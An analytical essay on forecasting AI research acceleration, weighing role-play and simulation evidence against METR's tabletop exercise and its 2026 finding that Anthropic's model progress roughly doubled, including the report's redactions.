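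Very few people produced this evidence. Armstrong supplied four of the six conflicts in Green's first comparison and later worked with him. Armstrong says he also told Green, with the editor's permission, that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to its reviewers. This doesn't make the results wrong, and Armstrong and Hutcherson had used an administrator who didn't know the real outcomes or what the researchers expected. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) maintains that none of the objections threatens his conclusion, but he also says it would be valuable for supporters of game theory to repeat the study. A replication by people who expected role-play to fail would be stronger evidence than results from one more conflict.

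### War games and a power company

Armed forces used role-play long before forecasting researchers studied it. Germany, for example, used it in 1929 to plan its war strategy. Yet many people who run war games deny that the games predict anything. A large game is expensive, so organisers may play it only once, and a single play shows one way events could unfold. Even in the conflicts Green studied, a single role-play was wrong 38% of the time.

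Practitioners value games for reasons other than forecast accuracy. Green cites the economist Martin Shubik, who thought that seeing a conflict from the other side gives players a perspective they could hardly get otherwise. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that games produce complications that no straightforward analysis would generate. A game that shows a commander his supply route is vulnerable is useful even if the enemy never attacks it.

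Some games have nevertheless anticipated events. During the Vietnam War, high-ranking American officers acted out the consequences of bombing North Vietnam. Armstrong, citing the journalist David Halberstam's history of the war, says they found that limited bombing would not achieve its military aims and that no bombing would be better than either limited or unlimited bombing. The president and his advisers chose limited bombing anyway, and it failed. That failure confirms only part of the game's result, because nobody can check what would have happened without bombing.

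Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, had a similar experience. In 1999 the government was about to split the country's remaining state-owned generator into three competing companies. Contact's executives played the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations. They ignored the results because the players' behaviour was so unlike what they thought competitors should and would do. A Contact manager later told Green that the role-play had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost".

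Both stories were told in hindsight, and a game that correctly predicted a disaster makes a better story than one whose disaster never came, so they can't show how often games are right. They do illustrate a practical difficulty. Decision-makers are most tempted to dismiss a role-play when it contradicts what they believe, which is also when it is most useful.

### When role-play does well

Armstrong recommends role-play mainly for conflicts between two parties that face a large change and have few precedents. Experts can often predict the response to a small change from experience, but a supermarket chain that has never sold appliances has no such experience.

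Role-play can lose its advantage when many groups are involved. From 1908, students at Washington and Lee University in Virginia held mock conventions to predict whom the party out of power would nominate for president. By 1984 they had been right 13 times out of 18. But in the 12 contests that also had opinion polls, the conventions picked the nominee eight times, and the candidate leading the polls at about the same time also won the nomination eight times. A convention involves dozens of states and interest groups, which are much harder to represent than just two sides.

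Role-play can be used well before a decision is made. Armstrong based the football case on reports from February 1982, months before the strike. The situation had to be simple enough to describe in about a page, and the people who would make the decision had to be known so that students could play them. If a new owner had bought into the league in May, the role-play could not have accounted for it.

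Armstrong advises running about ten sessions, five with one description of the situation and five with another that someone else has written independently, and adding more if the results differ. Green estimates that ten forecasts, including a week to write the description, cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time. Repetition averages out individual players' quirks, and a second description guards against one writer's bias. That bias can be large. Armstrong admitted making up some details of the drug case to make its extreme nature obvious.

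Nearly all these tests measured how well role-play predicted people's decisions. The role-players correctly predicted that the supermarket would accept Philco's plan. The partnership turned out badly, but predicting its outcome was not part of the exercise. A simulation of research work has to estimate how much people would get done, which the tests on conflicts did not measure.

Armstrong cites three studies in which role-play predicted how well people would later perform. In one, 57 soldiers entering a school for army recruiters acted out parts of a recruiter's job. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.27 with later success in training, compared with 0.11 for structured interviews and 0.09 for written tests, but a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in success. In another, a model based on role-plays by newly hired insurance agents correctly identified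 about 80% of those who would still be in the job after six months and a similar share of those who would not. These exercises had an advantage that METR's players lacked, because the jobs already existed and the people running the exercises knew how to recognise good performance.

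## What can a simulated exercise about AI research show, and how could it be tested?

Armstrong wanted to forecast decisions, and the students who played Philco and the supermarket could produce them by role-playing. METR's players could act out only part of what their exercise was meant to forecast. They know how they choose between projects and word requests, and how quickly they lose track of a colleague's work. But none of them could act out an agent with a 200-hour horizon, so the game master had to invent what the agents achieved.

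The outcomes that the game master invents can determine the result before anyone plays. Suppose a researcher gives agents jobs that would take her ten hours each to do herself. She spends two hours on every attempt and tries again whenever one fails. If the game master lets 80% of attempts succeed, a finished job takes her 2.5 hours on average, so she gets four times as much done. If he lets 40% succeed, it takes her five hours and she gets only twice as much done, even though she behaves the same way in both games.

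METR's measurements don't determine which rate a game master should use. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Few of METR's tasks require careful use of a limited resource, few punish mistakes, and none involves other agents. A METR researcher with several agents working on the same code and a fixed computing budget faces all three problems at once, and the game master can only guess how well the agents would cope.

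The players' own choices are better evidence. Tom Cunningham wanted reports in which a second agent had already checked every claim. METR could produce such reports now, and they would be useful whether agents made its staff 1.5 or five times as productive. Defence planners similarly prepare for serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely each one is. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use AI forecasts in this way, to choose which scenarios to prepare for.

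The players' complaints are good evidence that keeping up with other people's agents would be a problem, but the game doesn't reliably show how much time it would take. In each turn, the players had ten minutes to act out five hours of work. Nate Rush was overwhelmed by what his colleagues' agents had supposedly built, but he had only minutes to take it in. On the other hand, the work was imaginary, so he never had to read any code.

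### Which way the errors push

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments that showed this. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory. In the second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game. Asking students to explain the imagined event as well made no difference, so imagining it seems to have been enough.

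Later experiments found the same effect for winning a contest and for being arrested. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe to it. Repetition can strengthen the effect, which matters because Kwa hoped to run the game every month.

METR's players spent 40 minutes imagining very capable agents, so this error would raise their estimate, though it is unclear by how much. Carroll's football students also predicted the team's record for the season, and the effect did not appear in that prediction. Predicting a record is more like estimating uplift than answering a yes-or-no question is.

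The second error comes from obstacles that nobody thinks to put in the game. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, and the contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR then had six AI models try to improve the record. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but careful checking showed their gains were random noise. To reproduce this in a game, the game master would have to announce a success, remember that it was false, and let the player find out later.

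Leaving out obstacles can greatly inflate the uplift players report, because they compare imaginary days without trouble to real days they remember. Suppose a researcher loses four days in ten to unexpected trouble and works productively for the other six, and agents then make her productive work three times as fast. In a game without trouble, she does the same work in two days and reports an uplift of five. If real agents also helped her deal with the trouble three times as fast, her true uplift would be three. If they didn't help with it at all, she would need six days, and her uplift would be only about 1.7. Kwa let agents fail, so his game left out only part of the trouble.

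The players also chose their own goals, made their own plans and helped to judge how well they went. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who picked their own tasks still expected AI to save them time, but it made them slower.

But optimism doesn't always raise an estimate of uplift. A player who underestimates how long a project would take with the agents of February 2026 will also underestimate how much time the imaginary agents would save. If she is equally optimistic about both sets of agents, the errors cancel. She is probably more optimistic about the imaginary agents, because she has seen the real ones fail, so her optimism is likely to raise her estimate overall.

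The last error comes from playing only two days. A forecast of project duration from such a short game would be much too optimistic, since no training run or outside review can delay the players. The direction of the error is less clear for labour uplift, because mistakes that surface weeks later would lower the true figure, but practice would raise it. The players were using their imaginary agents for the first time, whereas real users would have months to learn what to delegate and to build tools for it.

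Most of these errors push the estimate up, so the true uplift from 200-hour agents is more likely below the players' range of three to five than above it. Nobody has measured the size of any of these errors in a game like METR's.

### The listening typewriter

Researchers who design computer systems can also try out a machine that does not exist yet by running a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person does the machine's job while someone else uses it. In the best-known early example, *Composing letters with a simulated listening typewriter*, Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz (1983) wanted to know whether people could write letters by speaking to a computer. Speech recognition was not good enough to test this directly, so a skilled, hidden typist typed what the participants said.

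The participants dictated letters and saw their words on a screen. Some had to pause between words, and others could speak continuously. The simulated machine recognised 1,000 words, 5,000 words or any word. Gould and colleagues concluded that some versions could be at least as good as handwriting or ordinary dictation, even for first-time users. They thought a machine that required pauses but recognised many words might already be useful.

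Murray, Arnott and colleagues at the University of Dundee repeated part of the study with a faster wizard, who used a shorthand machine that could keep up with normal speech. Their 1990 paper, *Experiments with a Full-Speed Speech-Driven Word Processor*, reported worse results. In the first experiment, only 38% of the words people spoke ended up in the finished document, and every participant rated the system as worse than writing.

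Real speech recognition products arrived in the 1990s. *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages* (Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues, 2016) cites a 1999 study by Karat and colleagues that measured how fast people could enter text with them. It also reports a new experiment with much newer software on a phone. The table gives speeds in words per minute.

| | By speech | By other means |
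|---|---|---|
| Simulated, first Dundee experiment, composing | 7.9 | |
| Simulated, second Dundee experiment, composing | 10.9 | 17.9 (handwriting) |
| Real, 1999, composing | 7.8 | |
| Real, 1999, copying | 13.6 | 32.5 (keyboard and mouse) |
| Real, 2016, copying short English messages | 153 | 52 (phone keyboard) |

The composing speed in the first Dundee simulation was very close to the real speed nine years later. The match is partly luck, because the studies used different people and tasks, but it shows that a simulation can give a useful estimate when participants can see real output.

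Conclusions about dictation depended on the comparison with handwriting as much as on the speed of the machine. In the second Dundee experiment, people composed by speech about as fast as Gould's inexperienced dictators had. But Gould's team thought speech could match handwriting, while the Dundee students wrote by hand much faster than they dictated. METR's players estimated from memory, rather than measured, how long the same work would have taken with February's agents. An error in that baseline changes the uplift as much as an error about the imaginary agents.

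The most durable finding was that mistakes were hard to correct. In the last Dundee experiment, most participants dictated first and corrected afterwards, spending about 17 minutes correcting for every five minutes dictating. In a separate comparison, people composed fastest when they could move the cursor by touching the screen and slowest when they had to move it by voice. Users of real systems in 1999 also struggled, because the software misheard their spoken corrections and they had to correct those too. According to Human Factors International, a design consultancy, difficult error correction was still one of the main reasons developers avoided speech. Even in 2016, most participants preferred to fix errors with the keyboard.

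Murray and colleagues also predicted that typewriters controlled only by speech would be acceptable only where people needed their hands free. This prediction proved less accurate, because recognition improved greatly and by 2016 the main alternative was a small phone keyboard instead of a pen or a desktop computer. The test conditions in 2016 favoured speech, since participants copied short messages in a quiet room and did not have to think of what to say. Still, speech's threefold advantage was a large change from 1999. The simulations had described one level of technology well, but their numbers did not apply to much better technology.

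The Dundee team told half the participants in its first experiment about the hidden operator and let the others believe the machine was real. *Listening typewriter simulation studies* (1990), a journal article on this work, calls participants' knowledge of the simulation an important variable. Those who knew about the operator rated the system higher. Perhaps they blamed its faults on the simulation and imagined that a real machine would have fewer. METR's players all knew their agents were imaginary, so they may have been too generous in the same way.

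METR could borrow the method's main strength, that people respond to something real. No hidden colleague can do 200 hours of work overnight, but METR has finished projects that took about that long. A game master could give a player one she has never seen, present it as an agent's work from the night before, and time how long she takes to understand it and find the known mistakes. Agents may make different mistakes from people, so some of the projects should contain errors copied from real agents. This would measure review time, which players now have to imagine and which is the most doubtful part of their estimate.

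### Games about competition between countries and companies

Other tabletop exercises about AI are closer to the conflicts that Green and Armstrong studied. In Intelligence Rising, players run governments and companies that are racing to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played over four years, totalling almost 200 hours. An independent expert questioned the game's three senior facilitators about what they had learned.

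The game's stated purposes are to explore plausible futures and raise awareness of catastrophic risks, not to estimate dates or speeds. The facilitators mainly describe patterns in what players did. For example, companies often stressed safety when talking to governments but neglected it internally, and all players tried to accumulate researchers, chips and data. Role-play has a fairly good record of predicting choices like these, which people make under pressure from rivals.

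Other patterns depend more on the game's rules. Teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, and disruptions to the chip supply slowed progress without stopping it. A game's designers largely decide how fast a team can advance and how much a chip shortage slows it, so these results may reflect the designers' assumptions more than the world.

The facilitators also became much more worried about the consequences of a race, especially a war between countries. The games may have taught them something, but they had also spent four years imagining such races, and repeatedly imagining an event can make it feel more likely whether or not it is. If they had written down their estimates before the first game, we could see how much their views changed, but we still couldn't tell which explanation was right.

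Even American players had difficulty switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. METR's players avoided this problem because they played themselves.

The AI Futures Project, whose timelines model Kwa simplified, also used war games when it wrote AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It listed them as one input alongside trend extrapolation and expert feedback. Combining these methods seems sensible, because a game can suggest how a government might react to a sudden advance, but a separate forecast has to estimate how fast the technology advances.

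### The variants Kwa proposed

One of Kwa's four suggested changes to METR's exercise is to give players agents with a 50-hour horizon, so that the results would help METR plan its next quarter. A smaller jump in capability would leave the game master less to invent, and METR could compare the game with real work fairly soon.

In another version, players would imagine that they already had all the tools to make full use of 200-hour agents. This would correct for their lack of practice, which probably lowered the first estimate. But Kwa notes that everyone would have to imagine more, and they would have more chances to leave out problems.

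A third version would simulate AI research itself. Kwa hoped it would show what delays people when most of the work is automated, and that its rough estimate of uplift could be used in models of AI timelines. The list of delays would be more useful than the uplift estimate, which would carry all the errors described above into those models. If players at an AI company kept running out of chips, for instance, modellers would have a reason to examine more closely how well labour can replace experiment compute.

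His last suggestion was a game that better represents people who run many projects at once. The original let players switch tasks every few hours. To simulate a researcher who checks on a different agent every five minutes, a player would have to switch every ten seconds at the game's speed, which leaves too little time to type. METR would need to slow the game down and simulate a single morning, perhaps with real agents doing small jobs in the background to create real interruptions.

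### A test with 50-hour agents

The 50-hour version is the best one to test, provided real agents don't reach a 50-hour horizon first. Kwa had good reason to warn that it could become obsolete before METR ran it. In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she called that forecast much too conservative. Newsroom America gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months. At that rate, agents would have gone from 12 hours in February to about 50 in October. If they have already passed 50 hours, METR should simulate agents with about four times the horizon of the best real ones and keep the rest of the design.

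Each player would first write down forecasts of what will happen when such agents arrive. These should cover uplift, the hours spent on prompting, reading and checking, the share of agents' jobs that fail, and how long it takes to notice a failure. Cotra's forecast is a good example to follow because it gave a range as well as a central guess. If players also give their 20th and 80th percentiles, about 60% of the real values should fall between them if the players are well calibrated, and far fewer if they are overconfident.

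They would then play and forecast again. Another group would read the rules and make the same forecasts without playing. Armstrong and Green made this comparison for conflicts, and it is needed to tell whether acting out the future adds anything to thinking about it. METR could also ask half of the readers to imagine a week in which the agents did well and the other half to imagine one in which they did badly. The difference between the two halves' forecasts would measure how much imagination alone changes the estimate.

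Two game masters would independently estimate how long a person would need for each job and how messy it is. Dice would then decide whether the agent succeeds, at odds fixed in advance. If the success curve has the same shape as in Kwa's game, a 50-hour agent has these chances on clean tasks:

| Time a person would need | Chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 94% |
| 10 hours | 80% |
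| 25 hours | 65% |
| 50 hours | 50% |
| 250 hours | 20% |

If one game master thinks a job would take 10 hours and the other thinks 50, the agent's chance of success drops from 80% to 50%. Recording both estimates would show how much the result depends on who runs the game. Kwa gave up rolling to decide whether a job succeeded, partly because it took too long, but a spreadsheet can roll as soon as a player enters a job.

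A second roll should decide whether the player can see that a job has failed. As a starting point, the roll could hide half of the failures, because METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that pass automatic tests. The game master would reveal a hidden failure one or two turns later, after the player may have built on it. Playing three or four days instead of two would leave time for this.

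Armstrong recommended about ten sessions for a conflict. Ten two-hour games with three players and two game masters would take 100 hours of staff time, plus preparation. That is less staff time than most experiments on uplift take.

When agents of the right ability arrive, METR would log its researchers' work for at least six weeks, long enough to include training runs and outside reviews. To get a fair baseline, it would randomly decide which jobs people do with the new agents and which with the older ones. METR should settle in advance how it will measure whether agents have reached the right ability, because changes to the method can change the result. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the method lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November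 should also make a 50-hour agent easier to recognise.

A 20% error in the time horizon would matter less than the difference between clean and messy work. If the true horizon were 40 hours instead of 50, the chance of success on a ten-hour job would fall only from 80% to 77%. But if messiness shortens horizons by a factor of three or four, the rough guess from Naam's figures, it would fall to between 55% and 61%. METR could check this directly by keeping all the requests from the game and giving them to the real agents later.

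Those results would distinguish two possible errors. If the agents fail more often than the dice odds implied, the game master misjudged the technology. METR could replay the game with the correct odds and see whether the players' estimate then matches the logs. If the agents succeed about as often as expected but people still get less done than the players estimated, the players misjudged themselves, which the role-play was supposed to prevent.

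Kwa's formula predicts that 50-hour agents would let people do 1.7 to 2.3 times as much as they could with 12-hour agents. A measured uplift of 1.2 would be strong evidence against the formula. An uplift of two would give it some support but would not show that uplift follows a power law, because the other two curves that pass through Kwa's estimate of three for 200-hour agents give 2.0 and 2.2 at 50 hours, too close for a small study to tell apart.

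METR could start one part of the test without waiting for better agents. When a reader doubted that AI could predict colleagues' comments, Kwa guessed that an agent with access to all of Beth Barnes's documents and past feedback could anticipate at least half of what she would say about a draft. Barnes works at METR and reviews its projects. Before each review, an agent could list the comments it expects from her, and someone who doesn't know who wrote which list could count the matches. A few dozen drafts would show whether Kwa is right, and whether the comments the agent misses are the most important ones.

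## How do the forecasts compare with what was measured in 2026?

METR's exercise was about hypothetical agents that Kwa expected in 2027, so nobody can score it yet. Other forecasts were about the pace of AI progress, which METR estimated at Anthropic in autumn 2026. Its central estimate, about twice the earlier rate, was higher than several forecasters had expected. But the estimate is so uncertain that even the most cautious of them may turn out to be right.

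### What forecasters expected

In a pilot survey described in the International AI Safety Report 2026, experts on AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance that six years of AI progress would happen in two. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of forecasting on other questions, gave a median of 8%. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that agents able to automate AI research would compress many years of progress into months.

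The AI Futures Project last ran its timelines model in August 2026. According to Lifland and colleagues, their co-author Daniel Kokotajlo chose the inputs for the most aggressive version, which put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI by November at less than 4%. Kokotajlo also gave a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

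In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

These forecasts cover different quantities. The survey asked about a threefold pace of progress sustained for two years, whatever its cause. The AI Futures Model's figure covers only the acceleration that comes from using AI in research, and Greenblatt's seems to as well. A company could therefore double its pace by hiring more researchers without contradicting either of those two forecasts.

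### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

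METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR combined the index with the interviews and internal figures to reach an overall judgement, which most of the team shared. They concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined.

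A doubling is surprising given the models of research output. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, explains why METR was surprised. Ideas get harder to find and much of past progress came from more chips, so a company would need a remarkable increase in something other than chips to double its overall pace. METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster.

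### How the estimate depends on the analysis

Brinsa points out that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions. These gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

Whether progress appears to speed up or slow down can depend on the assumed spread of question difficulty. Suppose a company's best score on a test rises from 50% to 80% in one year and to 95% in the next. Converting these scores into ability requires an assumption about how many questions there are at each level of difficulty. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution, progress in the second year is 0.95 times as fast as in the first. If they follow a logistic distribution, which has a few more very hard questions, it is 1.12 times as fast. If they follow a Cauchy distribution, which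 has far more very hard questions, it is 3.6 times as fast.

The three curves differ most near the top of the scale, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that its models already solve nearly everything in them. Saturation affects an index built from many benchmarks less than it affects a single test, but new and harder benchmarks would help more than a better statistical method.

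Adding other companies' models can also change Anthropic's scores, because an index of this kind estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration is an illusion. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the lower estimate is misleading.

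| Estimate | Anthropic's pace relative to its earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The estimated acceleration also depends heavily on the unreleased models. thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise improved at the old rate. The estimate was about 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model and rose to 1.9 with recent internal models.

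A one-time jump and a lasting acceleration can look identical for a year. If the score normally rises 10 points a year, one breakthrough worth nine points produces a rise of 19, and so does a near doubling of the yearly rate. The following year, the score would rise 10 points if the breakthrough was a one-time jump, or 19 if the faster rate continued. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their scores make a lasting change more plausible, but three models from about four months cannot show that it will last another year.

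The estimated acceleration depends as much on the earlier rate of progress as on the recent one, and METR warns that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025. If a normal year would have brought 12.5 points instead of 10, a rise of 19 points would be a 1.5-fold acceleration instead of a 1.9-fold one.

The index is good evidence that Anthropic has sped up, since every variant METR reports is above 1. It is much weaker evidence for a factor of two, so METR's judgement that the factor is about two depends heavily on internal data.

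### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but said this was substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

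The researchers mostly described AI as an assistant. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". Acceleration through assistance fits Kwa's exercise, in which people chose the work and agents carried it out, better than it fits the idea of AI designing its successor alone.

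The timing is harder to explain. METR thinks that causes other than AI contributed substantially to the acceleration when it began in late 2025. If those causes had kept their full effect while AI's contribution grew, the total should have risen well above two.

In one scenario that Lifland and colleagues consider, AI speeds up progress 1.2-fold in May and 1.7-fold in November. Suppose the total speedup from all causes was 1.9-fold in May and 2-fold in November. Other causes would then have contributed a factor of about 1.6 in May (1.9 divided by 1.2) but only 1.2 in November. This drop could happen if a new training method had brought easy gains that later ran out. It would be odd if the main cause other than AI was hiring, because the new researchers did not leave.

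Alternatively, the total may have risen during the year, and a single growth rate for the period since October 2025 would hide the change. METR lists recent increases in some growth rates among the reasons its estimate may be too low. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because much of the evidence METR used to compare the causes is secret.

The share of the extra pace that is due to AI determines how wrong the earlier forecasts were. The table multiplies the extra pace (the amount above 1) by that share. For example, if the total pace is 2 and AI explains 80% of the extra, AI alone gives 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8.

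| Total pace | AI explains half of the extra | AI explains 80% of the extra |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

Lifland and colleagues' figure of 1.7 is close to the 1.8 in the table. They may have multiplied the effects of the causes together, which gives $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.74.

Greenblatt's range of 1.15 to 1.3 would be right if the total were 1.3, which would not surprise METR. His forecast was also for the whole year, and AI's contribution seems to have grown during it. If it rose steadily from 1.1 in January to 1.2 in May and then to 1.7 in November, the average for 2026 would be about 1.4. That is above his range, but much closer to it than the November figure.

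The survey's threefold pace has not happened, even at Anthropic. At twice the earlier rate, the company would make four years' progress in two. To make six years' progress in two, one of the fastest-moving companies would have to sustain the top of METR's range for longer than anyone has yet observed.

### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether the report's conclusions depended on what was missing. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

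The missing evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers would need this evidence to test a calculation like Cotra's, which infers researchers' productivity from the pace of progress. If they knew how fast Anthropic's algorithms had improved before and after October 2025, they would not have to guess how much of the progress came from chips.

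METR's finding on bottlenecks is especially hard to assess. METR found no sign that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This contradicts the AI researchers who told Forethought in 2024 that the running time of experiments would be the main constraint. According to uncutnews.ch, METR also cautioned that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it was not confident in its latest view. Only METR and Anthropic have seen the data, and someone with a different theory of what limits research might have drawn another conclusion from them.

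Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. This is a good reason to hide which methods worked, but a less convincing one for hiding a summary measure, such as the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency, because a competitor would learn little from it about how to achieve the same growth.

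METR disclosed other weaknesses in the process. Anthropic had planned to let METR check how the company divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

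The dropped check concerns whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other research, which a measure of overall pace cannot show. A doubled pace is less worrying if safety research keeps up than if all the gain goes into capabilities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, therefore proposes that companies track more than benchmark scores, including how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to computing instead of people. These figures would also help to separate the effect of AI from that of hiring.

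In a survey of ways to compare agents, published by METR, Cunningham considers how their performance changes with spending and how it compares with human performance. Cost also matters when measuring automation. If an agent can do a researcher's task but costs ten times her wages, no company would use it to replace much of her work.

### What Anthropic said before and after

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

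METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

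Anthropic's public statement that the factor was less than two may have been literally true, since even the later figure for AI's contribution, 1.7, is below two. But a reader who knew only that statement could have assumed the factor was 1.2, and the difference between 1.2 and 1.97 covers most of the disagreement among forecasters in 2026.

The factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to respond if AI speeds up research beyond set thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. METR also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra went further and wrote that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic seemed to have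 crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

METR's May review of Anthropic's February report objected that the company had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI fully automated research, which is the kind of acceleration METR reported in November. The review also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests.

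Anthropic's public figures had changed by late September, when, according to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. After METR's report, McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

Anthropic's incentives are unclear. It was preparing to go public that November, and faster progress might appeal to investors but not to regulators. Its chief executive had also called on the whole industry to slow down, and evidence of a large acceleration supports that call. METR's independence from Anthropic is therefore valuable, even though Anthropic controlled what METR could publish.

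### Is the rest of the field speeding up?

Figures from OpenAI suggest a smaller change, if any. The company puts its growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index at 16.4 points a year, which is 1.17 times Epoch AI's figure of 14 for the best models from any company. That ratio compares OpenAI with the whole field, whereas METR compared one company with its own past. OpenAI could therefore have accelerated by more than the ratio suggests if its earlier rate was below 14 points a year.

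The two companies' figures are also less independent than they seem. A benchmark score may rise because a company has better algorithms or more chips, or because it gives its agents longer to work, and neither index separates these causes. METR could examine Anthropic's training compute directly, but nobody has published a comparable outside assessment of OpenAI.

Researchers can check the forecasts against public discoveries without access to a company. In August, METR published a study by Cunningham and Rush on whether language models had raised the rate of reported discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. A study from April sorted the improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun by whether they came from people or agents.

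Anyone can check the count of public discoveries, and each improvement in the speedrun is a measured gain in speed on one fixed problem. Both sources can still be misleading. More people may search for software flaws because AI has made it easier, which would raise the number of discoveries without making any researcher better at finding important ones. In the speedrun, the easy gains run out, so a steady rate of improvement could mean that AI is compensating for the growing difficulty of finding more. A company's best ideas for training large models don't appear in public counts, so these studies are poorly suited to detecting what METR saw at Anthropic.

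Combined revenue can also be misleading, because its growth can speed up without any company growing faster. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

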